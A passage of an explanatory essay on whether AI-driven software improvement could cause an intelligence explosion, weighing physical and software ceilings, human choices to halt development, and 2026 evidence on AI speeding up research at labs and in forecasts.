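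Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, estimated that economic growth would reach its thermodynamic limit in less than 400 years, or about 26 years after the invention of a superintelligence. Other arguments in the paper, about the end of civilisation, are much more speculative, but simple arithmetic gives similar figures for the heat limit. The earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use about 20 terawatts of energy. Energy use would match the sunlight after fewer than thirteen doublings, which would take under 400 years at one doubling every thirty years, or about 25 years at one every two years. But this limit applies to energy use, and better software on the same computers need not use more energy.

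The limit for software is unknown. Only a finite number of programs can run on a given machine, so r must eventually fall to zero, but Eth and Davidson saw no reason for it to do so just above human ability. They estimated that the brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood, and developers were already using nearly a hundred times as many to train the largest AI systems. Matching human efficiency at learning would by itself allow six or seven doublings of efficiency.

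An explosion would thus follow a curve that levels off, as Price expected for science, but it could reach a very high ceiling very quickly. If the ceiling were a millionfold improvement in software, reaching it would take about twenty doublings. If r were 2 and the first doubling took one month, nearly all of them would happen within four months, apart from any delay near the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, expected a large but limited burst. They thought it about 60% likely that better software would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

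People could also stop the process long before it reached physical limits. Chalmers qualified his argument by excluding what he called defeaters, which include disasters, active prevention and "disinclination". Disinclination ended the population loop when parents chose to have fewer children. The equations for artificial researchers likewise don't account for a company or government deciding to stop. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

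### The evidence of 2026

AI progress has sped up on several measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves predicted data they had not been fitted to, using four measures of ability. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration by April. The acceleration came from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. This training was a new method, like the successive kinds of computer in Kurzweil's charts, and the acceleration it produced does not by itself show that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

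Figures from inside Anthropic relate more directly to AI's part in the research. Cunningham and colleagues cite *When AI Builds Itself*, a 2026 report that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the company. Favaro and Clark found that each engineer was adding about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They also compared the research decisions of people with those of Anthropic's models. Models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

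Neither result shows that AI progress has sped up as a consequence. Engineers can write eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. The comparison of decisions matters more for the dispute about bottlenecks, because a researcher who makes better choices needs fewer experiments. But a win rate does not show how much computing power those choices save.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop directly using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double the research effort, a gain of about 15% per point. Leading models from Anthropic had gained 16 points since February 2025, and the company's engineers reported that AI now made them four times as productive.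 That is about 9% per point, so the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though Cunningham and colleagues thought it was getting stronger.

Both numbers in this comparison are uncertain. The fourfold gain comes from people's estimates of their own productivity. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) compares it with a gain of about twofold from a survey by its own researchers, and notes that both reports urge great caution. A twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. The threshold would fall to about 7% if algorithms were improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, and a true fourfold gain would already exceed that. But research inputs have also been growing faster, which raises the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

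Tests of AI on research tasks give mixed results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. METR points out that the problems in such tests are often unlike frontier research. Agents might solve textbook problems without being able to improve algorithms that experts have already refined.

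Some of the gains are also tightly limited. A program that already runs at half of its maximum efficiency can at most double its speed, however many artificial researchers work on it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of training more than others, which could make growth speed up and then stall when the remaining parts become the bottleneck.

AI's effects on the wider economy have been small so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Even where AI saves time, slower stages of the work can delay the result. A biologist's experiment depends on how fast cells grow, so more ideas can just lengthen the queue of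 experiments. Experiments in AI research have to wait for computers, but artificial researchers can shorten that wait by writing more efficient software.

The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that all its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest gave only even odds of its arriving before 2029. They now see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The forecast does not rely on the past ten thousand years of economic growth, so it would be just as strong or weak if Kremer had been wrong about the past.
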